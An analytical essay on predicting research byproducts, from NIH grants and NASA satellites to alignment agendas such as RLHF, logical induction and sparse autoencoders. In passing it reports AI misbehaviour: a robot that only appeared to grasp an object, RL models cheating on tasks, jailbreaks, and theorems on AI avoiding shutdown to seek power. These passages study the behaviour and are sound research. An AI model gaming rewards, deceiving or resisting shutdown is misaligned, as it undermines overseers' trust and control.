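Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could let reviewers identify the best 20% of proposals and then choose among them by lottery. If there were money for half of these, the average percentile score of funded proposals would worsen from about 5 to about 10. Their own estimate of how citations vary with score implies a nontrivial loss of up to 48 citations per grant. But a lottery would save reviewers' time and give economists a random comparison between funded and unfunded proposals, which they usually lack.

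Neither study tested forecasts of byproducts. NIH asks reviewers to judge a project's significance, approach, innovation, investigators and research environment, but does not ask who else might use the results. Li and Agha counted patents, including some for unplanned uses, but did not count those separately.

### When one project holds most of the value

Reviewers predict the payoff of single grants so poorly partly because a few grants produce far more than the rest. The median grant in Li and Agha's sample received 116 citations, well under half the average. Commercial value can be just as uneven. In Chapman's survey of NASA's spinoffs, 18 of the 259 cases accounted for almost half of the sales and savings.

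Suppose a funder supports 100 projects. Ninety-nine produce byproducts worth $1 million each, and one produces a byproduct worth $901 million. The total is $1 billion, so the average is $10 million, although no project's byproduct is worth close to that.

An evaluator who examines 20 of the projects at random has an 80% chance of missing the big one and reporting an average of $1 million. If the sample includes it, the reported average is $46 million. Over many evaluations these figures would average $10 million, which is the true mean, but each evaluation would be badly wrong.

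Examining all 100 projects fixes that problem but doesn't make the next portfolio predictable. Suppose each new project independently has a 1% chance of being worth $901 million and is otherwise worth $1 million.

| Big successes in the next 100 projects | Chance | Average value per project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | $1 million |
| One | 37% | $10 million |
| Two | 18% | $19 million |
| Three or more | 8% | $28 million or more |

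A funder who had one big success last time is equally likely to have one or none next time. An evaluator would need about 8,000 projects to estimate the average with a standard error of 10%.

A past success is also weak evidence of which team will have the next one, even when some teams really are better. If half of all teams have a 2% chance of a big success with each project and the other half have a 0.5% chance, the odds are four to one that a team that has just succeeded is one of the better ones. But its chance of success on its next project is still only 1.7%, compared with an average of 1.25% across all teams.

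Reviewers have some ability to spot exceptional work. Li and Agha found that grants with percentile scores near zero, the best scores, each produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants scored near the 10th percentile. That difference is as large as the average number of such papers per grant. Even so, a funder would have to support 20 of the top-ranked grants, rather than 20 near the 10th percentile, to get one additional such paper.

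### Papers that sleep for decades

An evaluator may also look too early. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied papers that attract little notice for years and then a burst of citations. They measured this in 22 million papers as follows:

1. Find the year t_m in which the paper received its most citations.
2. Draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to that peak.
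3. For each year up to the peak, subtract the actual citations c_t from the height of the line ℓ_t, and divide by c_t, or by 1 if there were none.
4. Add up the results:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

A paper whose citations rise steadily to the peak scores zero. A paper that receives no citations for ten years and then 20 in its eleventh year scores 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90, which would put it in the top 1%.

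Ke and colleagues scored papers on how delayed their recognition was. The scores ran continuously from low to very high, with most papers scoring low, so sleeping beauties differ from ordinary papers only in degree. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis rose sharply only in 2002, and citations to a 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide rose sharply only in 2007.

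For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Byproducts would produce roughly this citation pattern, though a citation from another field doesn't prove that the use was unplanned. Early assessment may therefore underrate research in general, and especially work whose main users are in another field and have not found it yet. In the example of 100 projects, if the $901 million result goes unnoticed for 20 years, a five-year review will value the whole portfolio at about a tenth of its worth.

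*Sleeping beauties cited in patents* reports an earlier finding that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were oriented towards applications rather than pure research.

However, this gives supporters of a neglected project little reason for optimism. *The occurrence of 'Sleeping Beauty' publications in medical research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) studied medical sleepers that patents cite, and found that the chance of waking falls rapidly the longer a paper sleeps. Five years with few citations is therefore weak evidence that a result is useless, but thirty such years is considerably stronger evidence.

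### A forecast about weather satellites

In the chapter "Predicting the Unpredictable" of their book, Ginzberg and colleagues try to estimate the value of NASA's weather satellites. The satellites had been flying since 1960 and were designed to improve weather forecasts, so valuing this planned benefit should have been much easier than valuing a byproduct that did not yet exist.

The chapter looks ahead in three ways:

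- Satellites should allow significant improvements in forecast accuracy by 1980, especially one to three days ahead.
- Some observers expected that data from a global experiment in 1978–79 would make forecasts for about a week as accurate as those then available for one day.
- Better forecasts, and better use of them, could save the United States $739 million a year.

The prediction for 1980 included no threshold for how much improvement would count, so it is hard to mark right or wrong. The prediction about week-long forecasts was more precise and far too optimistic. Forecasts did get much better, but meteorologists usually put the gain at about one day of lead time per decade. At that rate, going from one day to seven takes about 60 years.

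The $739 million was J. C. Thompson's 1972 estimate of the potential savings from perfect forecasts. About $322 million of it required only better use of existing forecasts. More than half depended on forecasts 30 or 90 days ahead. Ginzberg and colleagues pointed out that none of the studies they reviewed had identified any actual savings.

They had trouble measuring even how much the satellites had improved forecasts so far. Accuracy at the main American forecasting centre had improved mostly when it bought a more powerful computer. Until shortly before they wrote, the National Weather Service had run no controlled comparison of forecasts with and without satellite data.

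The clearest benefit was in storm warnings, since no tropical storm had gone undetected after the operational satellites entered service in 1966. Ginzberg and colleagues assumed that satellites had made storm forecasts 50–100% more accurate, which could have prevented about $100 million of property damage by 1973. But they put the real savings at $20 million at most, not counting any lives saved, because only a fifth of the population took precautions. The government spent $55.7 million on the operational satellites in 1974 alone.

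They concluded that nobody could reliably assess the programme's economic impact after 15 years. The engineering had worked, but its value depended on computers, on how weather forecasts reached the public and on whether people acted on them, for example by boarding up their windows. The value of a byproduct also depends on what other people do, and someone trying to predict that value may not know who those people will be.

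### AI forecasts of research

Several studies from 2026 test whether AI models can forecast research results. The easiest results to forecast are those of experiments that are ready to run. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 machine-learning experiments. They described a proposed change to a model, such as a new mix of training data, and asked an AI how much the change would help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model to choose which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark.

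*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 advances from eight sciences. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a certain date, which method would achieve it and when it would happen.

Other studies predict a paper's influence. In *SciImpact*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models two papers and asked which had more citations, patent references or other signs of impact. In *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a model that tracks where each topic is heading. It ranked papers from three fast-moving fields by a mixture of citations, software popularity and media attention.

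| Forecast | Study | Best result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking experiments by their gain | Wang and colleagues | Correlation of 0.77 | 0 |
| Better of two ideas | *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* | 77% | 50% |
| Which of four methods will work | Wu and colleagues | 79% | 25% |
| Whether an advance will happen | Wu and colleagues | 53% | 50% |
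| Which paper has more citations | Zhu and colleagues | 70% | 50% |
| Which paper has more patent references | Zhu and colleagues | 64% | 50% |
| Ranking papers by early impact | Ding and colleagues | Correlation just over 0.5 | 0 |

The successful predictions of experiments depended on records of similar work. Without those records, the average correlation in Wang and colleagues' study fell from 0.77 to 0.51. In one set of experiments, the weakest of 13 models did better with past results than the strongest did without them. Forecasters of byproducts will rarely have such records, because people don't run trials for uses they haven't thought of.

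The models Wu and colleagues tested could often predict how a problem would be solved, but not whether it would be. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time, more often than any of the six models. The models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. Some of that error may come from the test's design, since the only advances with dates to predict were those that had happened by March 2026. Newer models may do better on all these tests.

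Forecasts about whole fields have a different problem, which is that broad forecasts are easier to fulfil. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models propose ideas that researchers in 52 topics might take up, then looked for those ideas in later papers. Qwen2.5, a family of small models, scored higher than GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader. A prediction that vaccine research will help other fields is likely to come true because it is so broad, but it is of little use to a funder.

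Most of these studies test predictions of planned results or count planned and unplanned influence together. The patent test in *SciImpact* comes closest to testing for byproducts, because a patent shows some interest from outside academic research. But the patented use may be what the researchers intended. Both papers in each pair also had at least five patent references, so the models never had to pick out a useful paper from the many that no patent cites. Zhu and colleagues add that a model's training data may have included the more famous papers, in which case the model is partly recalling rather than forecasting.

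Impact scores could also mislead funders. The papers in Ding and colleagues' main test were at most about two years old, so any sleeping beauties among them would have counted as failures. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains models to judge research ideas by the citations they are likely to attract. If those are early citations, the models will learn to overlook work that other fields discover late. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used AI to simulate a year of new papers, which were less varied and less novel than those people wrote in the same period. If novelty search is any guide, a less varied literature would contain less that others can use.

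Researchers could test directly whether byproducts can be predicted by giving a model the proposals that NIH funded in 1995 and asking which would contribute to a drug for a different disease. They could then check the answers against Sampat's links between grants and drugs. The model would have to be trained only on text from before 1995, since any current model's training data includes text about the drugs.

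## What alignment agendas have left behind

Economists could study the byproducts of NIH and NASA work because both agencies kept decades of records. Alignment research is young and has no comparable records, but it does have case reports, similar to those on the HIV vaccine and Hilbert's programme. The same four tests apply to them: whether a result was unplanned, caused by the agenda, unlikely to have come anyway, and good on balance.

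Three cases are documented well enough to examine closely: a training method that companies now use in chatbots, a theorem about uncertainty in mathematics, and a neural network interpretability tool that biologists have adopted.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn a high score, called its reward. Somebody has to define the reward, which is easy for a video game and hard for a job like cleaning a table. A careless definition lets the program score well without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written definition with human judgement:

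1. The program tries things out, and a person sees pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. The person says which clip in each pair is better.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. The program trains to earn a high predicted reward, which produces new clips to compare.

The reward model gives the two clips totals r₁ and r₂, and turns them into a probability that the person will prefer the first:

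P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Researchers who spent two hours writing a reward function by hand got a less elegant flip. OpenAI presented the method as a step towards safe AI and as typical of its safety team's work. It also reported a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

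Paul Christiano saw reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a first step. He expected that people would eventually struggle to judge what an advanced system was doing, so he wanted later methods in which AI assistants helped them judge. Companies adopted RLHF much faster than those later methods. OpenAI applied it to language models, including InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In November 2022 OpenAI announced ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

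A second alignment project contributed to ChatGPT. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers a colleague justifying WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly by arguing that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Ngo (2026) recounts in *What just happened?* that a researcher who was on the team later described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Alignment researchers therefore helped to cause ChatGPT, but it was less clearly a byproduct of their work. A chatbot that follows instructions is doing what its user intends, which is alignment in the ordinary sense. Christiano and colleagues also wrote in 2017 that they wanted a method that would scale to large problems and that non-experts could use. If the aim was to make very advanced AI safe, however, a popular consumer product was not what the researchers were looking for, and RLHF looks like a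 Walpolian find with a partly foreseeable second use.

Other researchers would probably have developed the method anyway. Christiano and colleagues cited more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human judgements, and said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make this approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

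Christiano reviewed the work on RLHF in 2023 and still thought it had been worth doing. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the simple solution and seen where it fails. He accepted that RLHF makes AI more useful and so speeds up investment, but thought companies would have developed it anyway once it mattered to them. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

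Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of that effect came from RLHF. Christiano replied that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well, and that the public was mostly reacting to an easy interface and to progress it had not noticed.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than this suggests. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was happy to accept that. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. All of these figures are guesses.

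The evidence on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT is thin. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He treats the larger model as one that had also been trained on example answers. If it was the ordinary GPT-3, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of training on examples, because InstructGPT had both. Ngo also points to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and, he says, was trained without RLHF. But that claim began as an outsider's guess, and poor example dialogues could have caused the same behaviour.

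Christiano argues that RLHF would have come anyway, which means the agenda behind it deserves less credit as well as less blame. If companies would have developed it two years later, the agenda did little lasting harm by speeding up products, but it also gave safety researchers only a two-year head start. Christiano had expected the follow-up methods to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. He found this a compelling argument against the value of the head start, since researchers could have worked on something else until companies built RLHF.

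Whether RLHF's net value is positive depends on one's view of faster AI progress. People who mainly want useful AI can count it as a large success. Those who joined the agenda because they feared advanced AI have to weigh a modest gain in safety research against losing a few days or a few months of preparation time.

### Logical induction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked on questions with much less commercial appeal. Under its agent foundations agenda, MIRI sought a mathematical theory of reasoning and choice that would let engineers understand an advanced AI system before they built it.

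One gap in the existing theory was how to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it must give any provable statement a probability of 100%, even if nobody has found the proof. Real reasoners, including computers, have limited time, so they have to guess.

*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain it as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Very roughly, the market is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently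 will earn unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

Suppose a long calculation produces a string of digits, and a tenth of them are sevens, in no predictable pattern. For each digit, the market sells a share for 30 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a seven. A trader who sells one share for every digit collects 30 cents per share and pays out an average of 10 cents, so the profits grow without limit. A logical inductor can't allow this forever, so its prices must move towards 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has calculated yet.

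The algorithm achieves this by simulating the traders:

1. Each day it adds another trading strategy to its list, and it limits how much each strategy can lose.
2. It combines all their orders into one.
3. It looks for prices at which the combined order can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. A theorem about fixed points guarantees that such prices exist.

Many useful properties follow from this one condition. A logical inductor can learn a pattern among statements long before it could check them individually. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, without running into paradoxes of self-reference. But these guarantees apply only in the long run, so the probabilities it assigns on any given day may be badly wrong, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

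In the best-known later use, from 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the approach from beliefs to decisions, in a theory of how an agent with limited computing power should learn to choose. Demski had worked on agent foundations at MIRI. This is a real use by other researchers, but it hardly counts as a byproduct because they were working on much the same problem.

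Logical induction was also deliberate, since MIRI had set out to solve this problem as part of its agenda. MIRI almost certainly caused the result, though someone else might have reached it later. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had already based a theory of probability on gamblers who can't get rich, but they had not applied it to mathematical statements in this way.

The agenda lost support, but nobody disproved it the way Gödel disproved Hilbert's. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, noted that agent foundations had not gained much support among AI researchers. MIRI's leaders later decided that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and in 2024 they made policy and public communication their priorities. Others still work on the subject. *Richard Ngo's Shortform*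 reports that an organisation called Resolution was recently hiring for agent foundations research.

Logical induction has had few users outside the field in its first decade, which is some evidence that it won't gain many, though citations of Pearson's 1901 paper on principal components surged only a century later. The theorem has done no obvious harm, and so far it has been useful mostly to people who study the theory of reasoning.

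### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that the model packs more concepts into the list than the list has entries. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to unpack them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

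x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations and f is a much longer list. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from f. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the loss small. The loss rises with errors in rebuilding x and with the sum of the entries in f, and this second term pushes most of the entries to zero. Researchers hope each remaining entry stands for one concept a person can recognise.

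If that worked well enough, researchers could read a model's concepts directly and check, for example, whether it was deceiving its users. But nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare the results with, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the tool was useful for a practical task. In March 2025 they reported how well it detected harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised by "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

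They compared it with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns a weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples. They trained both on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

| Method | Training requests | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
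| One entry of the sparse autoencoder | Failed to fit | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 entries | Fitted well | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Smith and colleagues had expected the sparse autoencoder to do well on new kinds of request, because a few meaningful concepts should carry over better than many small correlations. It did not, and retraining it on conversations closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe did worse on the reconstructed activations x̂ than on the originals, so the sparse autoencoder was probably discarding useful information.

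The tool did help them find a flaw in their data. The harmless and harmful examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have told them apart without detecting harm. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on this kind of debugging with simpler methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the tool on artificial data with known features, and the tool recovered only 9% of those features.

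Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept the tool for exploring strange behaviour in models. In December 2025, Nanda (2025) described a broader change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with his team moving away from trying to understand models completely and towards methods it could test on practical safety tasks. Other groups still use sparse autoencoders, so the agenda has shrunk rather than ended.

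Failed research has been useful too. By publishing its negative results on sparse autoencoders, the DeepMind team warned other researchers against investing too heavily in them and showed that a linear probe, which takes little compute, can detect harmful requests very well. Jaffe's theory of spillovers predicts this kind of benefit when a group abandons a line of research and says so.

Sparse autoencoders have spread to biology. Biologists train AI models on proteins, DNA and cells, and these models are as hard to interpret as language models. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (2025) lists several studies that apply sparse autoencoders to protein models, including models of antibodies and protein structure. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the tool to images.

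Sparse autoencoders have performed worse than linear probes, but they might do better in science because they don't need labelled examples and may pick out something nobody has named yet. A linear probe does need labels, so the researcher has to know what to look for. Peng and colleagues therefore argue in *Position* (2025) that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones.

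So far the evidence of actual discoveries is weak. *Genome-Factory* (2025) includes a sparse autoencoder in a software library for DNA models, but describes it as an initial step and not a fully validated tool for biological discovery. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that two models of single cells had organised a good deal of biological knowledge but had learned little about how genes control one another. This is useful to know about the models, but it is not a new fact about cells.

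The use in biology is the clearest Walpolian byproduct of the three cases. Researchers wanted a tool to check AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and biologists are using it to look for patterns in living things. There is also good evidence of a causal link, since the single-cell study cites the language-model work that popularised the method.

But the underlying idea, sparse coding, is older than the alignment agenda. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to explain how the brain's visual system might represent images. Alignment researchers borrowed it from neuroscience, scaled it up and passed it on to other biologists, who might have found it without them. The alignment work probably let those biologists use it some years earlier, which will matter much more if they discover something with it.

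### Three smaller cases

Some other agendas have left results that people still use, though their histories are less well documented.

| Result | Original aim | What survives | Type of serendipity | Present users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking theorems | Impact measures: penalising an AI system for large side effects | Proofs that keeping options open is optimal for most goals in many settings | Roughly Walpolian | People arguing about whether advanced AI would seek power |
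| Causal influence diagrams | Showing whether a training set-up rewards an AI system for tampering or manipulation | Rules for reading incentives from a diagram | None: the main use was intended | A small group of safety researchers, and some who study fairness |
| Truth probes | Eliciting latent knowledge: getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check | Simple classifiers that separate true from false statements using a model's activations | Mertonian at most | Researchers who try to detect lies and monitor models |

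Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the power-seeking theorems. Suppose an AI system can reach three outcomes if it stays on and one if someone switches it off, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best for a randomly chosen goal. Staying on is then optimal for three goals out of four. The theorems extend this reasoning to more complicated settings. They concern systems that pursue a goal perfectly, and Turner has warned against treating them as strong evidence about the AI systems companies actually train.

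Influence diagrams and linear probes both existed before alignment researchers used them, so these agendas mostly contributed new questions and new rules for applying the tools. The truth probes also leave the original problem unsolved, because researchers can test them only on statements whose truth they already know, and accuracy on those doesn't show that the probes work where nobody can check. Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to be useful for monitoring advanced models with little compute, but they tested the probes on harmful requests, not truth.

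### How researchers judge the record

In August 2026 Ngo began a five-part retrospective on LessWrong, arguing that alignment researchers planned to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities and mostly did the opposite. In the second part, he traces much of the progress at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to people who justified their work as alignment research. By his account, the field's largest byproduct was faster AI development. He objects to trusting people with great power when they tend to produce the opposite of what they promised, though he doesn't claim to know that the faster development was bad for the world.

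Ngo is especially critical of a common defence of such work. Christiano argued that developing RLHF early would leave fewer easy gains for later and so make progress steadier and less dangerous. Ngo objects that people made the same argument for almost every cause of AI progress they were working on, always assuming that some other shortage would hold AI back. This is a fair warning about counterfactual arguments, since nobody can observe the world in which the work didn't happen, but it doesn't show that Christiano was wrong about RLHF.

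*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply on LessWrong, doubts that researchers had better options. It says Ngo would first have to show that enough people inside the AI companies shared the researchers' concerns to win a fight over safety. It also argues that MIRI's ideas were much harder to convey to researchers and company founders before there was experimental evidence. That evidence came when models trained by reinforcement learning began to cheat on their tasks. If this is right, faster AI progress helped alignment in one way, by letting researchers test predictions that had been purely theoretical.

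Ngo thinks agent foundations is the only part of the field that is reliably good to promote. He discloses that he now works on it, and says he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety. Wei Dai, an early contributor to the field, objected in the comments that Ngo had praised MIRI's clear thinking without mentioning its plan for a small team to build a self-improving AI.

Ngo replied that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully". MIRI set out to solve agent foundations first, so when it got stuck, it had not yet spent large sums building something it didn't understand. Dai answered that someone who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 had later told him that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards advanced AI. If so, starting with agent foundations was less of a safeguard than Ngo believes.

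Failing gracefully is also different from leaving something useful, since it means that a failure does little damage, which bears on only one of the four tests. Logical induction may be harmless partly because nobody can run it on a real problem. Other commenters pointed out that a deep theory of intelligence, if MIRI had found one, would probably have helped people build more capable AI as well as safer AI. One early contributor to agent foundations called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but saw little connection between it and the AI systems now in development, and he didn't want anyone to oversell it.

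Other researchers are more positive about alignment as a whole. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming better aligned as they grow more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the work is 10–20% done. Both are rough personal judgements about progress towards the main goal, so they don't show how much the abandoned agendas contributed.

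Nobody seems to have counted all the alignment agendas, including those that left nothing, so it is unknown how often a faded agenda leaves something useful. A large funder could start such a count by listing every alignment grant it made before 2020, with the aims each applicant stated at the time.

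## How much weight byproducts deserve when choosing between alignment agendas

The record of medical grants gives a funder some reason to hope that a serious alignment agenda will produce something useful even if it fails. But alignment differs from medicine and spaceflight in how much time its researchers have, how many projects they can try and whose benefit counts.

### Time, scale and beneficiaries

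In American data, public research took about eight years to raise productivity measurably, and alignment researchers may not have that long. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), the alignment researcher Adam Shimi wrote of a deadline of 5 to 15 years, which would fall between 2027 and 2037, so a result that went unnoticed for 20 years would come too late.

Some of the historical delay came from training scientists and putting up buildings, and software needs less of both. RLHF went from a research paper to ChatGPT in about five years. But software becomes outdated quickly, and a tool for inspecting one kind of AI model may be useless on the next kind. An alignment byproduct that nobody uses early may therefore have little chance of being used later.

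NIH can rely on averages because it funds so many projects. About 5% of its grants have an indirect link to a patent on an approved drug, so a funder with 1,000 similar grants could expect around 50 to have such a link. A funder with ten grants would have about a 60% chance of getting none (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Alignment funders are closer to the funder with ten grants. Shimi's essay ranges widely over the theoretical work of its time but discusses only seven agendas.

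A small field also has fewer people who might notice an odd result and use it. The AI industry is far larger, so a result with commercial value will find users quickly, while one that helps only with safety may not.

Most of the historical studies count benefits no matter who receives them. If a diabetes grant leads to a kidney drug, NIH has still done its job, because it exists to improve health in general. A charity that funds alignment to prevent an AI catastrophe is more like Nelson's specialised firm, which gains from only a few of a project's uses. Biologists' use of sparse autoencoders may reasonably matter a good deal to a national science agency and not at all to that charity, because their goals differ.

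### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Even a result that safety researchers use every day may do little for safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to score and compare AI models:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
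2. They combined these into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. At 100% the order is identical. A negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
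|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 29% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −31% |
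| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first five benchmarks in the table tracked general ability at least as well as tests designed to measure it. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. A company can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

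GPQA began as a set of hard questions for experiments in scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge. Researchers now use it to measure general scientific knowledge, and that use is a byproduct of the original work. GPQA is a great success by number of users, but training a model to do well on it makes the model more knowledgeable, not necessarily easier to supervise.

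Ren and colleagues give three reasons why people still describe such work as safety research. A team's reputation carries over to whatever it publishes, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe their projects to suit grantmakers.

A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), objected that these correlations describe past models more than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and their makers may have done more safety work on them. Choosing different models could also change a correlation. One of the researchers agreed that the figures don't show a causal connection and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for identifying which safety problems will persist as AI improves.

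Later tests support both sides. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to tests of capability than to one another, although the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main exceptions were tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

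Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend heavily on the scoring rule and the choice of models. One of their benchmarks asks a model to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated 71% with general knowledge, but accuracy on the safe records alone correlated only 16%. The latter figure had been 85% when they had tested just nine models. A funder shouldn't reject an agenda because of one such correlation.

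A high correlation with capability can even be good news. Suppose an agenda produces a training method that makes models honest, and every company uses it on its newest models. Those models would be both more capable and more honest than older ones, so scores on an honesty benchmark would start to correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues would welcome this, and would then advise safety researchers to move on to other problems.

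A better way to judge what an agenda contributed is to apply its method to one model and compare the change in safety with the change in capability. Ren and colleagues doubt the field would stick to this comparison, because a popular benchmark puts pressure on everyone to raise the score by any means. But a funder deciding whether to renew a grant could insist on it.

### A worked choice between two agendas

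Suppose a funder can afford only one of two agendas. Full success, meaning a working method for aligning very advanced AI, is worth 100. Agenda A has a 5% chance of full success and Agenda B has a 3% chance. Whether or not they succeed, A has a 70% chance of leaving a byproduct and B has a 74% chance. If a byproduct is worth v to the funder, the expected values are:

A = 0.05 × 100 + 0.70v = 5 + 0.70v

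B = 0.03 × 100 + 0.74v = 3 + 0.74v

B is better only if 0.04v is more than 2, so v, the value of a byproduct, has to be more than 50, or half the value of full success. To a funder who cares only about solving alignment, a byproduct is worth 50 if it raises somebody else's chance of solving it by 50 percentage points. No byproduct of an alignment agenda so far comes close to that.

These rates are illustrative and loosely follow how often NIH-funded papers reached an unexpected topic. Reaching an unexpected topic is a much weaker result than producing a useful byproduct. Nobody has measured either rate for alignment.

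The result depends mostly on the gap between the two byproduct rates. The last column of this table shows how many past agendas of each kind a funder would need to study to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level.

| A's byproduct rate | B's byproduct rate | Value at which B wins | Past agendas needed, of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | None | – |
| 70% | 72% | Above 100 | About 8,100 |
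| 70% | 74% | Above 50 | About 2,000 |
| 70% | 80% | Above 20 | About 290 |
| 70% | 90% | Above 10 | About 60 |
| 30% | 70% | Above 5 | About 20 |

So few alignment agendas have been finished that researchers could at best detect the largest differences in how likely agendas are to produce useful byproducts. A claim that one agenda is slightly more likely than another to do so will therefore remain a guess for a long time.

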